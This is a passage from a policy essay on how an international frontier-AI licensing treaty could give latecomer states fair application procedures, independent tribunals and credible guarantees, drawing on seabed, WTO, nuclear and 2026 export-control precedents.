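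The ozone treaty links obligations more carefully. Under Article 5, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the promised money and technology. If these do not arrive and a country cannot meet its limits despite taking all practicable steps, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties then take up the matter at their next meeting. Until then, nobody can bring a non-compliance case against the country, but it has no right to decide for itself that the limits no longer apply.

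An AI treaty could go somewhat further. While a complaint was pending, the refused applicant could suspend measures that mainly help the leading states, such as enforcing their chip controls or refusing imports from unlicensed countries, but it would stay under inspection and keep its security rules. If the breach continued past a set date, the applicant's limit on computing power for training would rise in steps, still under inspection. Laos would gain little from this because it has few chips to train with. South Korea, whose firms supply parts for advanced chips, could do real damage just by no longer enforcing the controls.

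## Independent decisions on applications

Ending exclusion automatically for qualified states leaves open who decides that a particular state has qualified.

### Inspectors, experts and judges

A decision on an application involves three tasks. Inspectors establish the facts, such as how many chips the applicant has and whether its regulator can really stop a training run. Experts compare those facts with the criteria. If the answer is no, judges hear the applicant's appeal. If one body did all of this, an applicant could not tell whether "insufficient security" described its data centres or somebody's foreign policy. One reasonable division would be:

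| Task | Who does it | How they get the job | What they see | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | A permanent inspectorate | A director-general hires them, with a limit on staff from any one country | Sites, chip records, logs, test results | Yes, unless the judges find a serious error |
| Applying criteria | A commission of about fifteen technical experts | Licensed and unlicensed states elect them by separate majorities | The inspectors' report and the applicant's reply | Yes, unless a large majority of the governing council rejects it in time |
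| Hearing appeals | Three judges from a standing pool | Long single terms, with lots deciding who hears which case | All of the above, plus secret evidence in closed session | Yes, on the regime and on every member |

International bodies have the most experience finding facts. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies inspect, report, and then depend on governments to act. The chemical weapons agency suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation, but the UN Security Council, where Russia backed Syria, took no stricter action. A licence applicant would have the opposite problem, because a report that it had done everything right would be useless unless somebody had to act on it.

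AI proposals mostly focus on inspection too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Their companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could also pause development, so the same network would establish the facts and decide how to act on them. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* comes closer to separating these tasks by suggesting a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and an "adjudication mechanism to settle disputes".

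The proposals differ more over who should make the final decision. Scher and colleagues give it to the United States and China, which must agree. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar aim but a less exclusive council. Five of its fifteen seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council and the other ten to elected states. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the five could not block one by themselves. If all five stayed away, the other ten would still make up the two-thirds quorum.

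That draft handles disputes less well. According to the commentary in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a state has five days to answer another state's concerns, after which the same council may mediate and recommend remedies. The draft also encourages states to take cases to the World Court where appropriate. This might be enough for a dispute between two members about a suspicious data centre, but an applicant the council had rejected would need a judge from outside the council.

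### Approval by default on the seabed

The seabed authority makes it hard for its Council to reject an application, and it also treats the Council's silence as approval. The expert Legal and Technical Commission examines a company's plan of work and makes a recommendation to the Council, a body of 36 governments.

Under the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, the Council must approve a plan that the Commission recommends unless it votes to disapprove. Disapproval requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. Three chambers have four members each, representing large consumers or importers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. The fourth consists of the developing countries among the other 24 members. The plan is also approved if the Council doesn't decide within the set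 period, normally 60 days.

If all 36 members vote, opponents need 24 votes to reject a plan, including at least three from each of the small chambers. Two investor states that support a plan can therefore prevent its rejection even if the other 34 members vote against it.

If the Commission instead recommends against the plan or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve it, but only with a two-thirds majority and no majority against it in any chamber. Three investor states could therefore block it. Much depends on the Commission, which decides by simple majority and whose members the Council elects from governments' nominees. A leading state that wanted to stop an application would do better to try to persuade eight experts on the Commission than 24 governments on the Council.

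The rule has two gaps that an AI treaty should close. The 60-day period begins only once the Commission recommends approval, so it never begins if the Commission makes no such recommendation. The Council can also allow itself a longer period, and the clause sets no maximum.

Governments can also obstruct applicants by never finishing the rules under which they would apply. To guard against this, the 1994 agreement lets a state whose company intends to mine request the mining rules, which the Council must then adopt within two years. If the Council fails, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application under whatever rules exist. Nauru made such a request in 2021. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline, and members disagreed about whether the quoted words obliged them to approve anything. Drafters who want such a default to work should state explicitly what happens to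 a pending application when the deadline passes, and leave the deciding body no discretion over it.

Approval by default could let an overworked council license a dangerous frontier AI programme by accident, but the seabed rule limits this risk by applying only after experts have made a positive finding. A weaker design treats the experts' own silence as approval. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a framework that OpenAI proposed for the United States in June, under which a developer could release a model if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then approve models it had not finished testing. A licensing regime could treat the council's silence as approval, but it should treat silence from the inspectors or the commission as a refusal that the applicant can appeal.

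### Indonesia applies in 2030

Suppose Indonesia applies for a frontier licence on 1 March 2030, under a treaty that divides the tasks as described above and uses the seabed voting rule. The secretariat has 30 days to confirm that the application is complete. Inspectors then have four months to count chips, read logs and order the Indonesian regulator to halt a real training run. The regulator halts it in twenty minutes. The commission finds by nine votes to six that Indonesia meets the criteria.

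The council now has 60 days. On day 52, the United States objects on security grounds. It has classified intelligence that a contractor at one of Indonesia's two large data centres passes information to the Chinese military. The charge is plausible, since Indonesia helped found China's AI cooperation organisation, but a government that simply wanted to exclude a competitor would make the same charge.

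Under this imagined treaty, a security objection suspends the licence until the tribunal has ruled. Indonesia has a month to appeal, and three judges have four months to decide. They hear the intelligence in closed session and conclude that it justifies removing the contractor but not excluding the country. They order the regime to issue the licence within 30 days, provided the contractor has gone, and order the supplier states to release the chips within another 90 days.

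| Stage | Deadline (days after filing) | How a leading state could stop it | Rule that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filing | 30 | Withhold sales records that Indonesia needs to account for its chips | Inspectors proceed with Indonesia's own count |
| 2. Inspection | 150 | Hold back money, so that no team is available | The applicant may pay for accredited auditors |
| 3. Recommendation | 180 | Block elections to the commission, or press its experts to stall | Experts serve until replaced; silence opens an appeal |
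| 4. Council vote | 240 | Gather enough votes to disapprove | A high threshold, with separate majorities |
| 5. Security objection | 240 | Claim that no one else may judge its security | The objection lapses unless the judges uphold it |
| 6. Appeal | 270 to file, 390 to rule | Leave judges' seats empty, or refuse to show its evidence | An outsider fills the seats; judges disregard what they cannot see |
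| 7. Remedy | 420 for the licence, 510 for chips | Refuse the export licences | None that a tribunal can apply by itself |

Indonesia would have had its licence in late October 2030, but the objection delays the chips by about nine months, to July 2031. For a state that discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, this delay reduces the licence's value by between 7% and 8%, which is tolerable, whereas an appeal with no deadline could eliminate that value entirely.

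If each of the seven stopping points had an independent one-in-ten chance of ending Indonesia's application, it would succeed only 48% of the time. In the earlier example, a state needed at least a 68% chance of success to make waiting worthwhile. At one in twenty, Indonesia would succeed 70% of the time. The chances aren't really independent, because a government determined to keep Indonesia out will try to block the application at every stage, and one that doesn't mind won't try at all. But this makes it more important to close the easiest routes for blocking an application, since a determined opponent needs only one.

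### Getting before a judge

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the World Court in April 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the other six never had to respond.

The three cases failed on 5 October 2016. The judges split evenly on the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it, according to ICJ's *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). The votes on India and Pakistan were nine to seven, as Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports. The majority held that the Marshall Islands had not shown that it was in a dispute with any of the three states when it sued. On this view, a dispute exists only if the defendant knew, or had no excuse for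 not knowing, that the other side opposed its conduct. The court therefore never considered whether any of the three had broken the duty to negotiate that it had affirmed in 1996.

In the British case, the judges from all five recognised nuclear powers voted to dismiss. The Japanese and Italian judges did too, so national loyalty doesn't fully explain the result, but an applicant choosing a court would still notice how the nuclear powers' judges voted.

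An AI treaty can avoid both obstacles that stopped the Marshall Islands. It can make accepting the tribunal's jurisdiction a condition of membership for every state, including the leading ones. It can also require written decisions on applications by fixed dates. If Indonesia were refused, it could then easily use the written decision to show that a dispute existed.

### The empty bench in Geneva

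For its first 24 years, the World Trade Organization had probably the strongest appeal system of any global treaty. In 1995 governments removed the losing side's veto over rulings, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But they still required consensus to appoint the seven members of the Appellate Body, which allowed the United States to disable it by blocking appointments.

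The United States blocked one reappointment to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. It complained that members made new law, missed their 90-day deadline and treated their past decisions as binding, and some other governments partly agreed. Each appeal needs three members, and by 11 December 2019 only one was left. Inside Trade's *Japan joins interim WTO appeals mechanism as reform talks continue* describes the body as unable to hear new appeals. In June 2025 the British government saw "no immediate prospect" of a solution, according to *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025).

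Losing states can still file appeals, and a ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. A government that dislikes a ruling can therefore suspend it indefinitely by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The United States has done this, and so did Indonesia in December 2022, after losing a case to the European Union over nickel exports.

In 2020, some WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its founding statement, reproduced in WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, relies on an existing article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets members agree to arbitration, so the United States could not veto the arrangement. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal. *MPIA Update* (2025) reports that a random draw in June 2025 selected five of the ten for replacement, and that the participants filled the places by consensus, reappointing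 one of the five.

The MPIA's membership has grown steadily. In October 2025 it covered 58 WTO members and 59.5% of world trade, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* counts Barbados as the sixtieth member. By 28 March 2026, WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) listed 34 participants, or 61 WTO members counting the EU's 27 states separately. The list includes China, Japan and Britain, but not the United States, India or South Korea.

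Excluded states could set up a substitute tribunal, as some WTO members did with the MPIA, but it would help them much less. MPIA members trade with one another, so a member that ignores a ruling can lose access to another member's market. A tribunal without the United States could rule that Indonesia deserved a licence, but it could not make the United States supply the chips.

Preventing the vacancy would be better. The Law of the Sea Convention does this for one kind of arbitration by having the president of its tribunal appoint arbitrators when a party won't. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part, and the president filled the remaining four seats. The arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China has rejected the ruling ever since. An outside appointing authority guarantees an applicant a hearing, which is more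 than WTO members now have, but it can't guarantee that the loser will comply. Governments are still considering permanent appeal judges for investment disputes, and UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, has a draft statute for such a tribunal.

### Security as a state sees it

The American objection in the imagined case rests on security, and states often argue that they alone can judge their security. The 1947 trade agreement, now part of WTO law, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. It lists the circumstances in which this applies, including war and any other "emergency in international relations". For decades governments mostly avoided asking a panel what those words meant.

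Ukraine brought a case against Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. In April 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that a panel must decide objectively whether an emergency exists, rather than accept a state's declaration of one. If there is an emergency, the state has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection to the danger. Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. The United States, an interested third party, had sided with Russia on the main point, arguing that no panel could review such a claim.

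In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The United States had defended the tariffs as necessary for national security, but the panels found that the global surplus of these metals was not the kind of emergency required. Another panel reached a similar conclusion about a US rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label. The US government rejected the rulings, repeated that the WTO had no authority over its security decisions, and said it would keep the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which it had left without judges, so the rulings never took effect.

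Trade officials could argue that most steel has nothing to do with war, but almost anything about frontier AI might be relevant to it. If a licensing treaty copied the words "which it considers necessary" without listing the circumstances in which they apply, a leading state could legally refuse every applicant. But the United States and China would probably not sign a treaty with no security exception, and such a treaty would leave no grounds for refusal when a security concern was real, for example if a contractor in an Indonesian data centre was a spy.

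The panel's 2019 approach offers a workable compromise. Judges would decide whether a specific danger existed and whether refusal was plausibly connected to it, and would leave the rest to the objecting state. Time limits would also help. In the draft treaty on the book's website, the director-general can tighten a computing threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A security objection could similarly suspend an application for a limited period, with the suspension lapsing unless the objector won a ruling in that time.

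### Evidence that nobody wants to show

Even a well-drafted exception is hard to apply if the evidence is secret. Some of the secrets belong to the applicant. Indonesia would have to show inspectors how it protects its models without revealing how to steal them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes technical methods that could support these decisions. With "confidential computing", a feature of recent chips, a developer and an evaluator agree on a program that both can read. They run it on the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions, and each learns only the result. The Board cautions that some states could probably break this protection. Rivals could also build and guard a neutral data centre together and run sensitive tests there. The Board reports that expert estimates for developing verification hardware that would satisfy states range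 from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. It adds that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outsider, so judges should expect evidence about chips, records and test scores, but little about those inner workings.

An article in War on the Rocks is more pessimistic about verification between the United States and China. It argues that each additional assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that attempts to limit the exposure leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Applicants could face a similar problem, because a leading state could keep asking for inspections, learn something useful from each one, and remain unconvinced.

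No chip can help with the objecting state's own secrets. The intelligence about the contractor might come from someone whom disclosure would endanger. British courts have handled a similar problem since the late 1990s by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue against it on behalf of someone facing deportation. The advocate generally cannot discuss the material with that person afterwards, so the person may be unable to offer an innocent explanation. A licensing tribunal could appoint a special advocate for Indonesia and also give its government a summary without the sources. The judges might read the file in Washington and take no copies.

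If the objecting state still refuses to show its evidence to any judge, the licensing treaty should require the tribunal to disregard it. In 1949, by contrast, Britain cited secrecy to withhold naval orders from the World Court in its case against Albania, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. Leading states would sometimes lose cases they ought to have won by withholding evidence, but that would be their choice, and they could still try to persuade the council by other means. An applicant has no comparable choice when it cannot see the accusation against it.

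### Whether independence makes a tribunal effective

Everything so far assumes that an applicant is better off with judges whom the leading states do not control. Eric Posner and John Yoo disputed this in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005). They argued that two states in a dispute need neutral information about the facts or the law. Arbitrators whom both states pick for a single case have reason to find an answer that both can accept, because they want to be picked again. Permanent judges, in their view, can follow their own ideals or the interests of states outside the dispute, and governments then ignore the judgments or stop bringing cases. Posner and Yoo compared tribunals by how often states used and obeyed them, and found no sign that the more independent ones did better. They attributed the success of the European courts to an unusual political union.

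Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They criticized the comparison and pointed out that governments kept creating independent courts, which would be odd if such courts undermined cooperation. They argued that governments do this because their promises to many other states are more credible when outsiders can judge their conduct. Governments can still limit the risk through the terms of the judges' mandate, the appointment process, and political and professional criticism. Helfer and Slaughter called this "constrained independence".

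Compliance rates are a poor way to compare arbitrators chosen case by case with a court that has compulsory jurisdiction. States that use arbitrators can choose not to arbitrate disputes they would not accept losing. The court hears those disputes too, so it may have a lower compliance rate even if it changes governments' behaviour more.

The WTO's history since then partly supports each side. The Appellate Body was among the most independent tribunals in the world, and the WTO's most powerful member disabled it, much as Posner and Yoo would have predicted. Helfer and Slaughter's theory better explains why the body worked for 24 years and why a large group of governments then made the effort to rebuild it for themselves.

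The argument for dependent arbitrators assumes that both parties matter to the arbitrator's future, and this assumption is weak for licence applications. Forty applicants might each bring one case in a decade, while the United States could be the opposing party in most of them. An arbitrator who hoped for more appointments would then have a reason to favour the United States. Standing judges with a single long term would have less reason to favour either side.

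Washington and Beijing would tolerate independent judges only if the judges were subject to some of Helfer and Slaughter's constraints. The Law of the Sea Convention has a useful one. Its seabed judges may decide whether the International Seabed Authority broke the rules or misused its powers, but they may not substitute their own discretion for the Authority's. In return, their decisions are enforceable in member states like judgments of each state's highest court. A licensing tribunal with that mandate could overturn a refusal that contradicted the inspectors' chip count. It could do little about a finding that Indonesia's regulator was "not yet mature" unless the treaty had already defined the requirements for maturity.

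## Whether leading states can bind themselves

A tribunal's ruling that Indonesia is entitled to chips will have an effect only if the leading state has already limited its freedom to refuse. That state can try to do so through law, or by placing something it values where it would be hard to recover.

### Who can take a country out of a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty if all the parties agree or if it follows the treaty's exit clause. If there is no such clause, a state can generally leave without the others' consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give a year's notice. Drafters could therefore make a licensing treaty harder to leave by omitting the clause. But the United States and China would be unlikely to sign a frontier AI treaty they could not leave, since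 even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice.

Withdrawal ends a state's future duties, but under Article 70 it does not undo legal situations that the treaty has already created. If Indonesia received its licence in 2030 and the United States left in 2032, Indonesia could argue that its licence was still valid, but a state still waiting for a decision could not make that argument.

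The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who can end one. Presidents have increasingly ended treaties on their own. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right.

In 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty, or spending federal money on withdrawal, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes this as the first statute to bar a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a Senate-approved treaty. Marco Rubio, then a senator, was one of its two lead sponsors. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Rubio, now Secretary of State, said in spring 2026 that Washington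 would have to re-examine its relations with NATO.

Nobody knows whether the courts would uphold the NATO statute. In 2020 the Justice Department advised that only the president can decide to leave a treaty. It was defending the administration's failure to give Congress the 120 days' notice that a different statute required before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on observation flights. That opinion binds neither Congress nor the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) distinguishes powers that a president may use until Congress restricts them from exclusive powers that Congress cannot restrict. If leaving a treaty is an exclusive power, the NATO statute is void. In July 2026 Brookings hosted a session on what a legal challenge would look like.

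Even a valid statute of this kind would only partly protect an AI pathway, because a president could stay in the treaty but never approve an export. A speaker on Lawfare's podcast made the same point about NATO in 2024, saying that Congress can cut off money or authority but is poorly placed to make a president act.

A statute for an AI pathway should therefore remove a power rather than impose a duty. It could exempt chips for a state's inspected data centres from American export licensing once the tribunal confirms that the state qualifies. Shipments would then go ahead if the president did nothing. Congress would have fairly strong legal authority to do this, since the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce. A chip company that lost a sale could also sue in an American court more easily than Indonesia could.

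The president would still have emergency economic powers, unless the statute limited those too. A later Congress could also repeal the statute, and no statute can easily make American engineers teach foreign ones what they know. A domestic law would add even less in China. The legislature's standing committee formally approves the ending of important treaties, but the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so neither could hold the leadership to a promise it wanted to break.

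### Why lenders began to trust the English crown

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, is the classic account of a government that gained by limiting itself. England's Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to tax, judges became harder to dismiss, and Parliament had shown that it could replace a king. This made lenders more willing to lend to the government, whose debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the late 1730s.

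Later research has made the effect look slower and less certain. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after the Glorious Revolution. David Stasavage argued that lenders' trust rose and fell with the fortunes of the Whigs, the party many lenders belonged to. If he is right, limits on a ruler are most believable when the people they protect have a share of power. Creditors had that share through their seats in Parliament. A latecomer such as Indonesia would have no seats in Congress, so it would have to rely on Americans who gain from its admission, such as chip sellers and data-centre builders.

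Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner are more doubtful about promises between states. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argue that states comply with international law when their interests coincide with it, when they need to coordinate, when they expect to deal with each other again, or when a stronger state forces them. In their view, the law itself gives states no additional reason to comply. They do think that treaties help clarify what counts as cooperation, and that a legislature's approval shows other governments how much support a promise has at home.

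These accounts are compatible because Parliament could refuse the king money, while a treaty partner often has nothing comparable to refuse. Goldsmith and Posner's argument therefore counts heavily against an entry clause that exists only in a treaty, and less against one that American companies can enforce in American courts. China has no close equivalent to this kind of enforcement, so a latecomer that needed Chinese approval would have to look for guarantees outside the law.

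### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals worldwide.

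The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The government's reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was a public version of the more restricted Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*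 blamed the company's attitude, while a source close to Anthropic denied it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the flaws exposed by the technique were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

An outsider cannot easily settle that argument, partly because the letter gave no details of the security concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from every country. The article calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs US export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy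 departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

Allied governments received no exemption. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and urged countries to diversify, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). President Macron said France would not buy models from companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", as quoted in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). DW also reports that Washington turned down a British request for special treatment, but the British government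 denied making one, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June by letting more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and lifted it on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company would also give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

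The order broke no treaty, and the concern behind it may have been sincere. Its quick end could reassure a potential latecomer a little. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, had predicted that access would return, partly because the ban also hit foreign researchers whom American laboratories need. That need is a material restraint on Washington, but it would protect Kenya less, because Kenya supplies few of those researchers. An applicant should also notice that one department could issue the order under an existing power, without a vote or a review by other departments, ten days after the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing. A statute that exempted qualified states from export licences would not protect them if the department could still send this kind of letter.

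### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 additions to the prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted ones. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would require a licence to export some designs for stacked AI chips.

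The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source exports, and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry took comments until 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until final rules arrive.

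Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry gave the misuse of AI for cyberattacks as one reason for the revision, and said it was routine and aimed at no particular country. Publishing a draft and inviting comments gave other governments far more warning than the American letter did. But China's draft could matter more to a state that wants to train its own frontier models, because it would restrict the transfer of technology, though not its use, possibly for years. The American order stopped foreigners from using two products for less than three weeks.

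China's licensing rules could also affect the alternative that excluded states have to joining the regime, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and even the simplified process requires a licence. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Exemptions depend on the kind of transaction, so Indonesia and Kazakhstan would apparently not receive one for having helped to found China's AI cooperation organisation.

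### Money and models held by a third party

Both governments have reserved the power to cut off foreigners when they see a danger, and neither is likely to give it up by treaty. An applicant might do better with a guarantee that makes the leading state lose something automatically. The simplest is a deposit from that state, which a custodian would pay to the applicant if the tribunal found a refusal unjustified.

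Iran agreed to something like this in January 1981, in the settlement that freed American hostages in Tehran. It placed $1 billion of its own released assets in an account from which a tribunal in The Hague could pay successful American claimants, and it promised to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The money already deposited was a real guarantee, and the account paid claimants as intended. But the top-ups depended on Iran keeping its promise, and from late 1992 it let the balance stay below the minimum. The tribunal found Iran in breach in 2000.

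A deposit also has to be large enough to deter a leading state from refusing. If that takes an additional expected loss of 35, as in the earlier example, and the state sees a 70% chance that the custodian would pay out, the deposit has to be worth 50. For frontier AI that could mean hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rich government might treat the deposit as the price of refusing. There is also no obvious custodian. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, so China would hesitate to leave a large deposit in Europe.

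A leading state could instead deposit a frontier model with a custodian, which would hold the encrypted weights and release them to the applicant after a wrongful refusal. The custodian could check that the file contained the promised model by running it on its own computers and comparing its answers with the original's. No single official would need to be able to open the file, because the key can be split among, say, seven holders so that any five, but no fewer, can reconstruct it.

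Escrow is weak because the deposited model would go out of date. Open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public ones, so an escrowed copy of a public model might be worth less than a free download once it is older than that. The leading state would have to replace the file at least every quarter, and it could stop doing so. Depositing stronger, unreleased models would solve this but would create an extremely attractive target for thieves. Releasing the file would also make little sense if the dispute was about whether the applicant could keep a frontier model secure. The tribunal could instead order the custodian to keep the weights and run the model for the applicant. This is safer, but the applicant would be a customer without its own copy of the model.

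### Chips that need several keys

A 2024 RAND paper describes offline licensing, in which a chip performs only a set number of operations before it needs a new key. If one government issues the keys, it gains another way to cut customers off. Several states could instead issue the keys jointly, with the chip accepting a key only when enough of those states have signed it.

The number of signatures a chip needs to run determines how many states it takes to stop it. If five states hold signing keys and a chip needs four signatures, any two of them can stop it by refusing to sign, whereas stopping a chip that needs only three signatures takes three states. A latecomer would be safer if its chips kept running unless four of the five states signed an order to stop them. Washington could not then switch off Indonesia's data centre by itself, but the regime could still respond if Indonesia broke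 the safety rules.

Shared keys could also bind the leading states. If the chips in American and Chinese frontier data centres needed a new key every month, a state that defied the tribunal might have its own training runs stopped. This is the most powerful of the guarantees, and probably the hardest for a government to accept. The US military would not want its computing to depend on approval from Beijing, and China would feel the same about Washington. Negotiators could limit the key requirement to clusters for frontier training, but a government might then move its training to chips that don't need keys.

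The locks could also fail for technical reasons. The owner of a data centre has years of physical access to the chips and can try to remove the locks. A state whose companies design chips can order new ones without them. AI models are also getting better at finding flaws in software, so a lock written in 2028 would do little to restrain a state with the best hacking AI of 2035. The regime would therefore have to replace the locks regularly, with the leading states' help.

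### Machines that few countries make

Leading states already depend partly on other countries, even without a treaty. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes, along with equipment and materials from Japan and factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Shamir suggests that such countries could coordinate to show Washington that AI depends on them too. Under a licensing regime, they might jointly promise to stop selling and servicing equipment for any leading state that ignored the tribunal.

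The threatened cutoff would take effect slowly, because chips already in American data centres would keep running and chip factories would keep working until their machines needed parts. A leading state a year from a large advantage might accept the loss. The suppliers would also lose their best customers, and the Netherlands has little reason to do that for Kenya's sake unless the treaty makes Dutch benefits depend on Kenya's.

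The United States also has leverage over the suppliers. Its rules cover foreign products that contain enough American technology, and they have stopped ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling advanced equipment to Chinese customers, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The suppliers would therefore be trying to restrain a state that partly controls their machines. A reader commenting on Shamir's article argues similarly that hosting Anthropic's servers in Europe would not have protected Europeans from the June order, because the order applied to Anthropic as an American company.

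China has shown that dependence on another country's supplies can restrain even the United States. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to re-export products containing its rare earths, and ASML was among the companies preparing for disruption. China then suspended the measures until 10 November 2026 during its dealings with the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Each government had something the other needed quickly, and they settled on a temporary truce. Most excluded states have no comparable leverage, so they would need to be part of a deal between states that have it.

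### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

Two parties who don't trust each other can exchange things in small steps. Each step should be small enough that neither party gains more by quitting with what it has just received than it expects to gain from the rest of the exchange. Agreeing who goes first is often the hard part, as the United States and the Soviet Union found in 1946.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan on 14 June 1946. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onwards, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages and after the system of control was working.

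Five days later Andrei Gromyko offered the Soviet alternative. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out most of the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission adopted the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

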